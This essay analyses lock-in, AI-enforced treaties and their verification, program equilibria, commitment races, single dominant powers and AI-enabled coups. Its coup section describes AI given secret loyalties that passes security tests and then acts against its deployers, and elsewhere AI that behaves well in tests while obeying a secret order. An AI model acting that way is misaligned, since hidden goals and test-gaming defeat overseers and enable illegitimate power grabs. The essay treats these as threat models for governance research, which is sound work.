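Alice might not need an enforced constitution if she never died. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. It is unclear how much death has limited past dictators. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and Communist China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Both could be true if most dictators lose power in some other way before old age matters. In that case, a longer life would help a ruler most once loyal machines had removed the risk of a coup.

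Mortal rulers could get a similar result by designing their successors. Most new minds will probably be AI systems, and their makers can choose what those systems want. Parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects were designed to approve of him wouldn't need secret police. Even in a democracy, a generation that designed its children to agree with it could end moral progress, if that progress depends partly on young people growing up with different views.

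People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could make himself unable to doubt his faith, and a party member could do the same to prove her loyalty. Even a small change can last, because someone who chooses to want to obey a teacher, and to keep wanting to, won't want to reverse the choice later. A controller who did this during a holding pattern could still attend every debate, but no argument would change her mind.

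Space settlement could make the distribution of power permanent. MacAskill isn't confident, but he thinks star systems will probably be easier to defend than to attack. An attacker would have to cross many light years, probably in full view, and would know only where the defender's resources had been years earlier. The defender could also surround the system with dust, which would devastate ships travelling near the speed of light. Whoever claimed or bought star systems first might keep them indefinitely. They could do so soon after AI speeds up technology, because launching small, fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

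### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler doesn't need all this technology from the start. Suppose a world government can secure its power for ten years, and in that time develops the means to stay in power for another twenty, and then for another forty. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*, by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine added more than a year to their life expectancy every year.

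A government can last forever only if its yearly risk of losing power falls faster than 1/*t*, where *t* is the time since it began. Suppose the risk is 10% over the first ten years, 5% over the next twenty, 2.5% over the next forty, and so on. The government then has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk instead stays at 10% in every stage, the government will eventually fall, even though each stage is twice as long as the one before. But it would still have a 35% chance of surviving its first 10,000 years.

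The same mathematics applies to a truce between deliberators, which could also last if the parties kept making it safer. Early action is dangerous because a controller can begin the process before anyone knows how to complete it. MacAskill thinks someone could probably reach escape velocity already. The American founders may even have reached it, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds institutions that enforce the founders' liberal ideas.

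### How much might be settled this century?

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. It equals the average squared distance from that point, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

Suppose the future will turn out either worthless, scored 0, or excellent, scored 100, with equal chances. The average is 50 and the variance is 50², or 2,500. A fall of a third leaves about 1,667, and it could come about in very different ways:

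- There is a one-in-three chance that this century settles the outcome completely, and a two-in-three chance that the odds are still even in 2100.
- This century is certain to change the odds to about 79 to 21, in one direction or the other, but doesn't settle anything.

Variance would also fall if the world became certain to turn out well, so the estimate doesn't mean that there is a one-in-three chance of permanent dictatorship. Two thirds of the variance would remain after this century, so even MacAskill doesn't expect everything to be decided by then.

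MacAskill attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans. These other causes would account for more than a sixth of the total variance, and they include struggles between human controllers, which obedient AI would not end. He presents the figure as his own view without deriving it, and it depends heavily on how soon very powerful AI arrives. In a summary of the essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* (2025), he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at more than one in three.

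### How a temporary measure becomes permanent

Lock-in can happen without anyone intending it. Jedlička points out that technologies and institutions often become hard to replace because people have coordinated around them, spent money on them and built routines that depend on them, even if they were never the best option. *Here Are The Pathways* also describes a form of long-term power concentration that results from economic or political imbalances, without a deliberate overthrow.

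A hypothetical case shows how an emergency order could become permanent rule. Terrorists use AI to design a deadly virus and nearly release it. Alice's government responds by creating an emergency council with the power to monitor every biology laboratory and large data centre for two years. The council's AI monitors them well and stops several plots.

When the two years are up, the legislature has to decide whether to renew the order. The government has already paid for the surveillance system, thousands of people work on it, and hospitals have reorganised their research around its permits. Repeal would cost far more than renewal and might let the next virus through. The legislature renews the order and also lets the council license AI models, because the terrorists had used an unlicensed one.

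Licensing gives the council influence over who makes the next decision. Approved companies grow rich and support politicians who favour the system, and those politicians take advice from approved AI. This AI learns from the council's rulings, so citizens who ask it whether the emergency is over get answers that reflect the council's views. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a similar loop, in which institutions influence users, users influence AI, and AI influences institutions. It concludes that this loop may be harder to escape than the lock-in of one person's values.

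Thirty years later, medicine has kept the original council members healthy, and they choose their own colleagues. They require every ship leaving the solar system to carry an AI that enforces the council's rules, so that nobody can build the virus elsewhere. The council now governs distant star systems, although nobody ever proposed this and Alice might have been sincere at every step.

The first few votes matter most in a case like this. If the chance of repeal is 30% at the first vote and halves with each renewal, the order has about a 51% chance of never being repealed. The first two votes account for more than four fifths of the total chance of repeal. If the chance instead stayed at 30% at every vote, only about 3% of such orders would survive ten votes.

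Governments sometimes let emergency powers lapse, and opponents could stop this sequence of events at many points. It is most plausible when the danger is real and lasting, because the council's defenders are then partly right. MacAskill expects rapid AI progress to create such dangers, giving leaders good reasons to build surveillance systems that also secure their own power. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that once a society has done the initial work of making itself stable for a few decades, it might take little extra effort to stay stable for far longer.

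### Hasn't everything always changed?

MacAskill argues that civilisation could settle into a lasting state despite having changed throughout history, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles. The analogy shows only that past change is compatible with future stability, so his argument depends on whether the causes of change will disappear. A commenter on his summary argues that they will fade, because values and institutions change largely in response to changes in technology, economies and populations, which should slow greatly after a period of explosive growth.

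In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky agrees that technology could remove many causes of change, including death, natural disasters and governments' limited control over what people do. He is less sure that it could end competition between societies, because a government in full control at home could still face attack from abroad. That competition might end if one power gained an overwhelming lead, if the major powers divided the galaxy between them, or if settlements were easy to defend. It might also continue forever and fill the galaxy with beings who do little except fight for resources. Karnofsky is far from confident about any of this.

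So the objection is fairly strong while several powers can still conquer each other, but much weaker once one of them rules everyone. Even if change continued, it might not help the deliberators, since a war that overthrew Alice's constitution might replace it with Bob's.

### Wouldn't the institution decay?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality leads to stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he notes that cities, firms and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever, but it "consistently rots".

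Researchers disagree about whether firms become more likely to fail as they age. *The mortality of companies* describes one view, that firms become more fragile with age because they accumulate rules and get stuck in old relationships with customers and suppliers. On another view, which fits data from Italy, Spain and France, a firm's risk of dying is roughly the same at any age. Even a constant risk would eventually end an institution meant to last forever. At 1% a year, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be less than 0.01%.

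Firms have competitors and their founders leave, but an AI-run institution could store its founders' minds and ban its competitors. Old software usually fails because the machines and programs around it have changed, and a dominant institution could stop those changes too. It would stagnate as a result, which would be safe only if no rival was still advancing. Hanson expects competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, far too late to help anyone now waiting to reflect.

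### Can anyone copy a goal exactly?

A file is easy to copy exactly, but the meaning of a goal stored in it could still change. For example, AI judges might interpret a constitution that protects "persons" completely differently once they learned more about minds. Hanson doubts that an AI's values will be separate enough from the rest of its thinking to stay fixed while it learns. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't identify and rule out every source of drift in an AI's goals.

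Checks against the original would help a lot with random failures. In the earlier example, Alice's instructions had about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 versions of her AI. If checks caught and repaired 99% of the failures, that chance would rise to about 99%. Checks would help much less with a flaw in the original, because every copy would share it and a majority vote among the copies would confirm it.

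But lock-in can happen even if values are copied imperfectly. Alice may be satisfied with an institution that mostly shares her values, and an institution that drifts from her dogma to a slightly different one still hasn't given anyone the chance to reconsider. The objection gives more reason to doubt that Alice would get exactly what she wanted than to think that others could recover from the lock-in.

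### Which early acts can people reverse?

Some early acts leave more options open than they seem to. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might later give up power or reflect at length, although he thinks dictatorship makes extensive reflection less likely. Even if nobody could conquer anyone else's star system, ideas could still spread between systems. The first spacecraft to reach a star might build only basic industry and a radio telescope, then wait for instructions. Launching it would determine very little about how people eventually used that star, except that it might determine whose instructions the machines obeyed.

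An act is hardest to undo when it changes who could undo it. If Alice passes a bad law, her successors can repeal it once someone persuades them that it is bad. If she also designs successors whom nobody can persuade, the law will stay in force even though they have full power to repeal it.

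## Could agreements between rivals protect the time to reflect?

In the bargaining model, Bob would willingly commit to a permanent 70/30 split, but nothing stops him from breaking the agreement once he is stronger. AI makes this problem worse by shifting power quickly. But AI might also solve the problem, because people could build machines that keep carrying out an agreement after their owner no longer wants them to.

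### How AI could enforce a treaty

MacAskill sketches such an agreement in Forethought's essay on persistent path-dependence. Two countries sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI to uphold it, and each verifies that the other has done so. If one country's leader later orders an attack, that country's own forces refuse. The two countries don't need a world government to enforce the treaty, and both avoid the losses of war.

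*Treaty-Following AI*, by the legal scholars Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi, describes a similar design, in which a government's AI agents follow its instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. The treaty might forbid them to attack another country's critical infrastructure or support a coup there. This exception has to hold even when the government badly wants to remove it.

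For such a treaty to protect a long reflection, several things have to be true:

- The AI can apply the treaty to weapons and situations that its drafters never imagined, without looking for loopholes on its controller's behalf.
- It refuses orders to break the treaty, and also refuses to help build a replacement that would obey them.
- Each side can confirm this about the other's AI without learning its military secrets.
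- Neither side keeps a force outside the arrangement that could win a war, such as a hidden data centre full of unrestricted AI.
- The checks continue through every upgrade.

If engineers can make AI obey a person, they can probably make it obey a text as well. Proving to a suspicious rival that the AI obeys the text is much harder. MacAskill thinks such proof would be possible in principle, given enough progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system.

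*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two further problems with ordinary promises. A penalty that deters a country today may be trivial once AI has made that country far richer and stronger, and a country's intentions may change when its leaders do. In the earlier example, Bob gets 3 by keeping his word and 8 by breaking it, so only a penalty worth more than 5, or half of everything in dispute, would deter him. The damage to his reputation is unlikely to be that large, especially if he no longer needs anyone's cooperation. The paper therefore also considers *foreclosure guarantees*, steps such as an AI-enforced treaty that make it difficult or impossible for a country to destroy its rivals even if it later wants to.

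The guarantee doesn't have to be perfect. Without one, Alice had reason to strike first if the yearly chance of Bob pulling ahead was above about 3%. If she thinks there is an even chance that a guarantee would hold him to the old terms after he pulled ahead, she can tolerate a yearly chance of about 7%. If she thinks the guarantee is 80% likely to hold, she has no reason to strike, however likely he is to pull ahead. Patell and Guest likewise think restraint is hard to make credible to a rival who is sure the United States will gain overwhelming power, but easier when the rival is unsure of US capabilities and intentions.

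### What can inspectors check?

Most research on verification concerns computing power, because frontier AI needs large numbers of specialised chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how to oversee projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors have to check that the declared work follows the rules and that nobody is doing undeclared work, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks:

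- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- ordinary espionage

The last three need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

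Some work on verifying agreements between rivals is under way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a digital fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator must later show that its declared work would have produced the same traffic. But the design is only schematic and doesn't address whether the declared work was allowed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as usable now, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

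Suppose Bob gets 5 if he complies, 10 if he cheats undetected and wins everything, and 4 if inspectors catch him in time and he has to fight an even war. He does better to comply as long as the chance of detection is above five in six, or about 83%. Six independent layers of checks would reach that level if each caught only 26% of violations. If only the three layers that rely on people worked, each would have to catch 45%. If the same loyal staff could defeat all three at once, the three layers would be little better than one.

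All this depends on catching Bob in time. A secret training run might take months, which would give Alice a chance to respond, but loading a finished model onto hidden chips could be much faster.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that an agreement not to build superintelligence might need little enforcement, because no state would want to build it if it trusted the others not to. Verification would then only have to assure each state that the others were complying. This argument is less plausible once AI is reliably obedient, because a state no longer has to fear losing control of what it builds. Bob, who prefers 10 to 5, then has a reason to cheat even if he is certain that Alice is complying.

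So the treaty needs a penalty for cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares two arrangements. In one, chips only help prove compliance, and states punish violations in other ways, such as leaving the agreement. In the other, the chips enforce international rules directly. Direct enforcement doesn't rely on anyone's willingness to retaliate, but whoever controls the rules gains power over everyone's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

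By late 2026, researchers were much closer to verifying a cap on large training runs than to verifying that an army would refuse to attack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on the size of training runs as a proxy, because the field doesn't yet understand AI safety well enough to verify something closer to what states would want. Inspectors might confirm that a model passed a test, but Bob's army could behave perfectly in tests and still obey a secret order.

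Rivals could control what an AI can do without having to read its mind. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a scheme in which an agent must supply a mathematical proof, before each operation, that the operation respects the agreed limits. A computer checks the proof, so the parties don't have to trust or inspect each other's agents. But the proof covers only the cases that the contract's model of the world allows. That model can be fairly complete for a payment system, but probably not for everything an army might do. Somebody also has to ensure that the agent can't act through a channel that bypasses the proof check.

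### Programs that can read each other

Suppose verification worked perfectly, so that Alice and Bob could each read the other's AI in full. Game theorists have studied this case since the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz gave it a standard definition in 2004. Each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses the player's action. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

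The payoffs below come from the earlier example, in which whoever attacks first wins 80% of the time. If both attack at once, each has an even chance of winning. Alice's payoff is listed first.

| | Bob keeps the peace | Bob attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps the peace | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| Alice attacks | 7, 1 | 4, 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so Alice and Bob both attack and get 4 each. Now suppose both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, keep the peace. Otherwise, attack." The programs match, so both keep the peace and Alice and Bob get 5 each. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program attacks and she gets at most 4, so she has no reason to switch, even though they play only once and no court can punish her.

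The trick is fragile because a single extra space in Bob's program makes the texts differ, and both sides go to war. Two countries that built their AI separately would never produce identical systems. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses more flexible programs, including one called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement that both will cooperate. If there were a proof of P, both programs would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, and both programs cooperate. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*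 (2022) mentions a related program by Critch and colleagues, which cooperates if its own cooperation implies that the opponent will cooperate.

We may not be able to prove things about real AI systems, so another approach is for each program to simulate its opponent and copy what it does. If both programs did only this, each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever finish. To prevent this, each program can cooperate without running a simulation, say 5% of the time. The chain of simulations then stops after about 20 steps on average, and each program in the chain copies the cooperation of the one it simulated. In our table, Alice could exploit the unconditional 5% by always attacking, but she would get only 4.15, less than the 5 she gets from mutual cooperation.

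This method fails with more controllers. If five controllers each simulate the other four, every simulation starts 3.8 new ones on average, and after ten rounds there are more than 600,000. Each controller could stop this growth by cooperating unconditionally more than 75% of the time, but then a controller would gain by attacking.

Even with two players, transparency makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that the equilibria of the ordinary game remain. If Bob submits a program that always attacks, Alice can do no better than to submit one too.

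The game also assumes away verification, the hardest part of a treaty. The program a player submits is the one that acts, and nobody can replace it afterwards. In reality, Alice might show Bob one system and deploy another, or change it the following week. Even if she gave him an exact copy, he couldn't simply read the billions of numbers that make up a modern AI. Program equilibrium is best seen as showing what verification could achieve if it worked.

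### The danger of committing first

The ability to make unbreakable promises also lets people make unbreakable threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls credible commitments "dual-use" because they can help people cooperate but also enable extortion and brinkmanship.

In our example, war is worth 4 to each side, so Alice should accept any peaceful division that gives her more than 4. Bob can exploit this by ordering his AI to attack unless he gets 59% of everything, and making the order impossible to cancel. If Alice learns of this before she makes a commitment of her own, her best response is to accept 41%. But she can do the same to him. If both make the demand at about the same time, their demands total 118%, and they go to war.

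*The Commitment Races problem* argues that everyone has a reason to commit early, before learning what others have done or thinking much about it. This could be very bad for reflection, because the person who stops to think ends up submitting to those who didn't. Greater intelligence might not help, since a controller could make a rash commitment and then pass it on to her AI.

Christiano favours restricting binding commitments, mainly to stop people from locking in poor views, but the restrictions could also limit such races. He thinks totalitarian governments, which people usually associate with this kind of lock-in, account for only a small part of the danger, and he isn't sure a global democracy would do better.

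He doesn't specify which commitments to restrict. A simple rule would allow binding commitments only when everyone affected had agreed to them. This would permit Alice and Bob's treaty, but not Bob's demand for 59% or a zealot's order to punish future heretics. The rule would be hard to apply when someone had signed under pressure. It would also have to be in place before anyone made an unbreakable threat, and enforcing it might require as much inspection as the treaty itself.

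### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

As long as neither Alice nor Bob knows who will win, both have reason to promise to respect the loser.

Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting over everything. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill applies this argument to the leading country in AI. He thinks a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. This holds for anyone who gets less value from each additional slice. Someone who values every slice equally would be indifferent, apart from the losses from fighting.

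Because their AI systems may decide the contest before Alice and Bob can negotiate a detailed settlement, Christiano suggests some minimal agreements that they could reach in a hurry:

- They both cut themselves off from news of the contest until they have reached a better agreement.
- Long after the contest, they divide the resources according to an accurate prediction of what they would have agreed to if they had never learned who won.
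- The winner simulates what the loser would have done after winning. If Alice does this carefully enough, she can't tell whether she really won or is herself part of Bob's simulation, so she has a reason to treat him as she would want him to treat her.

He calls these ideas "pretty weird" and doesn't claim to have a solution. For the two sides to cut themselves off, Alice's AI would have to hide the result from her for as long as the talks lasted, even if she was winning and could end the talks at once. For the prediction to work, both sides would have to trust whoever made it. An early agreement can help people agree on what to enforce, but they would still need an enforceable treaty, because in every case something has to hold the winner to the bargain.

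Christiano's tentative best guess is that people would first make quick agreements so that slow deliberators didn't suffer a huge competitive loss. Many could then take years or decades to decide what to do with their share. He had imagined at least ten years for this, and perhaps a generation, but conceded that even ten might not be realistic.

### Treaties that expire

An early agreement will probably contain mistakes, which is a good reason not to make it permanent. MacAskill recommends *explicitly temporary commitments*, under which major new laws and institutions would lapse after a fixed period unless people renewed them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued to James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

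Expiry dates can also make a deal easier to reach. When the United States and other countries created Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, they began with interim agreements. Negotiations for a permanent version started five years later, and it took effect four years after that. MacAskill thinks the temporary start helped get the other countries to join. He would use the same approach for questions that nobody is yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights AI systems should have and who may use resources in space.

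Twenty years might be far too long if AI is changing the world every few months. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after computers had done a certain amount of work. Suppose a treaty lasts until computers have done twenty times this year's total computation, and the yearly total doubles every year. The treaty would expire during its fifth year. Faster progress would bring the review forward, which is sensible if people can keep up, but it would give them less time to prepare.

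Expiry dates are a particular problem for peace agreements. If Bob expects to be stronger than Alice when the treaty ends, he can refuse to renew it except on his own terms. Alice can foresee this, so the original commitment problem returns, and she may want to attack before the treaty expires. Repeated dealings help only while both sides expect them to continue. One answer would be to let different parts of the treaty last for different periods. Rules about space or AI rights could lapse every few years, while the ban on attack and the inspections continued until both sides agreed to replace them.

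A shorter guarantee might be enough if the danger is temporary. Patell and Guest note that a rival may expect to catch up eventually, in which case American restraint only has to last until it does.

### Trading between different values

Alice and Bob may still disagree after they finish deliberating. An enforceable treaty would let them trade instead of fighting over whose values win. In the Forethought essay on convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a fairly conventional utopia, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the minority could have all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, even if the minority started with very little power.

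People can also use the same resources to satisfy different values. If Alice cares only about bliss and Bob only about wisdom, dividing the universe equally gives each half of what they want. A single society whose members were very blissful and very wise might give each 90%. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent negotiators to find many such bargains and write contracts that nobody can break.

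Trade works less well when each side wants as much as possible of one particular thing. If Alice wants to fill the universe with worship of one god and Bob wants worship of another, no shared activity will satisfy them both, even though their values look similar. Alice would find it easier to trade with an environmentalist. Majority rule could also prevent trade if most people banned something that a minority valued very highly and that did the majority almost no harm.

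Threats could do much more damage. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whatever he chooses, the world is worse by his standards than if she had never existed. Even a few threats, if carried out, could ruin an otherwise excellent future. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, and each unit of deliberate harm cancels out 50 units of good. The total value falls from 100 to 49. If each unit of harm cancels out 100, the future is slightly worse than nothing.

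MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifice. They aren't sure that every side would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who will.

Trade is also hard to combine with waiting. Alice has to know what she wants before she can exchange one part of the future for another, and she is waiting because she doesn't know yet. If she sells her claim to distant galaxies today under an unbreakable contract and later concludes that they mattered most, she can't buy them back without the owner's consent. While she is undecided, she would do better to agree on shares and procedures and leave specific exchanges for later.

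### Is the treaty itself a form of lock-in?

A treaty strong enough to protect reflection for centuries would rule out many possible futures, including every one in which one signatory conquers another. By the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, it would therefore lock some things in. Critics can fairly ask why people should make this choice now, when they have postponed other choices because they don't trust their present judgement.

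The objection is weaker against a treaty that settles little. In discussing rights to space, Christiano notes that people would struggle to understand the situation well enough to write a fair final division. They might instead agree on a process for deciding, one flexible enough to handle surprises. A treaty that bans attack and sets up such a process rules out much less than a constitution for the universe would.

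Even a short treaty has to settle who takes part, how much power each party starts with and how they can change the rules. A treaty between governments would probably guarantee their sovereignty, so it might protect a dictator as securely as a democracy. MacAskill points out that a country could use AI to lock in its own institutions without ruling the world. If the treaty forbids outsiders to interfere, the people of that country might never get the chance to reflect, even if the treaty works as intended.

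Requiring more parties to approve an amendment blocks more bad amendments, but also more good ones. Suppose an agreement has five parties, and each independently has an 80% chance of supporting a good amendment and a 20% chance of supporting a bad one. If all five must agree, a good amendment has a 33% chance of passing and a bad one about a 0.03% chance. If four are enough, those chances rise to 74% and about 0.7%. A four-party threshold would also let four parties vote to take the fifth's share.

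Refusing to sign a treaty can also close off options. If rivals would otherwise fight, or race to commit themselves first, one of them may soon lock in far more than the treaty would. Signing therefore looks better than refusing when the treaty forbids force and leaves most other questions to a process that people can revise. The case for signing is much weaker if the treaty also fixes what people may value, or gives a small group permanent control of the machines that enforce it.

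## Would one dominant power make waiting safe?

A treaty between Alice and Bob requires each to trust machines that the other built. If Alice were so strong that nobody could attack her or catch up, she wouldn't need a treaty, and she would have no reason to strike first.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain. A world democracy would qualify, and so would a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement. An AI-enforced treaty that no country could break might also be a singleton, so anyone who wants such a treaty has to ask who would control it.

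### What a single power could do

In the earlier example, having one controller instead of five raises the chance of waiting out a century from about 8% to 61%. A single power could also enforce bans that fail if even one country ignores them. In a February 2026 conversation with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill suggested banning the settlement of other star systems before 2100, because the first to arrive might keep them for good. He calls this *lock-out*, a firm commitment meant to keep later choices open.

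Central authority can also make people more generous. Suppose a million people care mostly about themselves, but each values a dollar spent on ending poverty at a thousandth of a dollar spent on herself. None would give a dollar alone. But if a law makes everyone pay a dollar, each person loses one dollar and gets a million dollars spent on poverty, which she values at $1,000. MacAskill doubts that superintelligent negotiators could replace the law, because anybody could drop out at the last minute. People might even alter their minds to stop caring about poverty, and so have no reason to contribute. This argument supports having an authority that can tax, but a democracy could do that as well as a dictator could.

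Some people who worry about extinction favour concentrated power because each additional actor who can release a plague or build an AI that nobody controls adds to the risk of disaster. MacAskill doesn't think this view is crazy, but he doubts that a single ruler would guide humanity to a nearly ideal future.

### How would anyone become dominant?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI could grow into a de facto world government. This seemed more likely when people expected AI to go from subhuman to godlike within days. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that other actors will now probably see the change coming and try to stop anyone from getting too far ahead. Nvidia already limits how many chips it sells to any one company, to keep its customers competing, and governments could do something similar on a larger scale. MacAskill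 cited work by Tom Davidson, a colleague at Forethought, and others, whose best guess is that once AI automates AI research, about five years of progress will happen in one. They give perhaps a 10–20% chance to a much larger leap.

If dominance doesn't come about by itself, the leader has to take it, as in the pivotal act that Herd discusses. This would involve the sort of attack that waiting was supposed to avoid. Alice's AI would break into her rivals' computers, sabotage their AI projects, and then watch the world's laboratories and data centres for new ones.

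Alice could aim for less than world rule. One of Herd's readers pointed out that stopping anyone else from taking over in the foreseeable future may be much easier than controlling the world forever. Other governments could then keep running their own countries, but they would have to let Alice monitor their computers. They would also face the commitment problem again, because they would have to trust her not to demand more once she was even stronger.

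Whether such an attempt would improve the odds depends heavily on how long the reflection needs to last. Suppose a failed attempt ends the waiting for everyone, while a successful one leaves a single controller with a 0.5% yearly risk of ending it. Compared with a truce among five controllers with the same yearly risk each, the attempt would then need the following chance of success to be worthwhile:

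| Length of the reflection | Chance that five controllers keep the truce | Chance that one controller keeps waiting | Chance of success the attempt needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 97.5% | 99.5% | 98% |
| 10 years | 78% | 95% | 82% |
| 100 years | 8% | 61% | 13% |

So if fast AI systems could finish the reflection within a few years, a risky bid for dominance would make little sense. If people need a century, the case for it is much stronger. Even then, the table omits the people killed in the attempt, and it applies only if the winner still wants to wait. A leader who has just sabotaged the rest of the world's AI may not want to consider other people's views on ethics.

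Herd would prefer a joint moratorium. MacAskill suggests it might begin with a panel of experts, including some sceptics, announcing that AI had started to drive its own rapid improvement. Governments would then meet to decide what to do over the next year or more. He prefers this to stopping now because a ban on new training runs would let less careful developers catch up with the leaders. Everyone could also keep stockpiling chips, so progress would be even faster once somebody broke the ban. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe an alternative from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, called "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development.

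Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single international body with the exclusive right to build advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits fairly and enforce a global ban on all other advanced AI projects, though companies could still build narrow AI. This would remove much of the rivalry between countries, but it would make control of the consortium extremely valuable.

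### Seizing power from inside

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three ways in which a few people, or even one person, could take over a country, including an established democracy:

- A political or military leader replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- The people who build AI give it a secret loyalty to themselves. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup after the army has deployed them.
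- A few senior people keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power until they can stage a coup.

Coups used to need many willing people. Suppose a plot requires 1,000 soldiers and officials, and each has a 1% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.004%. If AI replaces all but ten of them, the chance rises to about 90%. Making AI more reliably obedient doesn't help prevent such a coup, because a leader who replaces the army with loyal machines relies on their obedience.

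Davidson and his co-authors want AI developers to enforce rules against such misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable models with several parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. MacAskill would also require developers to publish the rules their AI is meant to follow and give the government strong evidence that the AI has no hidden goal. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that such a project prepare response plans for internal power grabs. It also recommends that a team separate from the people who manage the risks estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development.

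These are sensible measures, but most of them depend on somebody who can refuse the leader's orders. Independent suppliers and auditors protect Alice's country only while she can't replace them. If her government dominates the world, no foreign power can make her keep them. The safeguards therefore have to be in place before she becomes dominant, and the AI would have to refuse to help remove them, which means it couldn't be fully obedient.

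Dominance could also make conflict within the government worse, because the winner gets the whole world. If two of Alice's ministers each suspect the other of planning to seize the AI, they are in much the same position as Fearon's gunslingers. If such fights add a 2% chance each year that somebody takes over from within, a single power's chance of waiting out a century falls from 61% to about 8%, the same as for the five rivals.

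Even if nobody staged a coup, continued deliberation would depend on the patience of Alice and her successors. MacAskill expects any single ruler to have mistaken moral views, even after reflection. He also thinks the people who reach such positions are worse than average, and mentions Stalin, Hitler and Mao. A dictator would also have no equals to argue with, and such arguments are part of how people improve their ideas.

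### One democratic state

We can compare the main alternatives by how they deal with rivalry, abuse of power and mistakes.

| Who controls the most powerful AI | Rivalry | Abuse of power | Correcting mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Largely ends if the state becomes dominant, but others may attack before then | One successful coup could be enough | Depends on that state's voters, courts and future leaders |
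| A coalition of democracies | Low among members while they stay together, but continues with outsiders | Harder if several governments have a real say | Members can challenge each other, but may also block good changes |
| Many holders | Continues indefinitely | Harder for anyone to rule everyone, but local tyrants can survive | People can try different ideas, but it is hard to stop a dangerous one |

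The best case for one state is that it can act quickly and that some states already limit their leaders' power. Herd notes that the countries ahead in AI have done well under centralised government for a couple of centuries. Their institutions would only have to last until people finished reflecting and built an AI with good values. But if a democracy that controlled AGI failed even once, the new ruler might keep power permanently. A reader replied that these governments have worked well because their power isn't very centralised, since even a president needs many other people to cooperate. Obedient AI could remove that protection by making those people's cooperation unnecessary.

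Having one dominant power therefore looks best if one well-governed state already has a large and safe lead, if attacks are so easy that several powers couldn't coexist, and if the period of reflection will be short.

### A coalition of democracies

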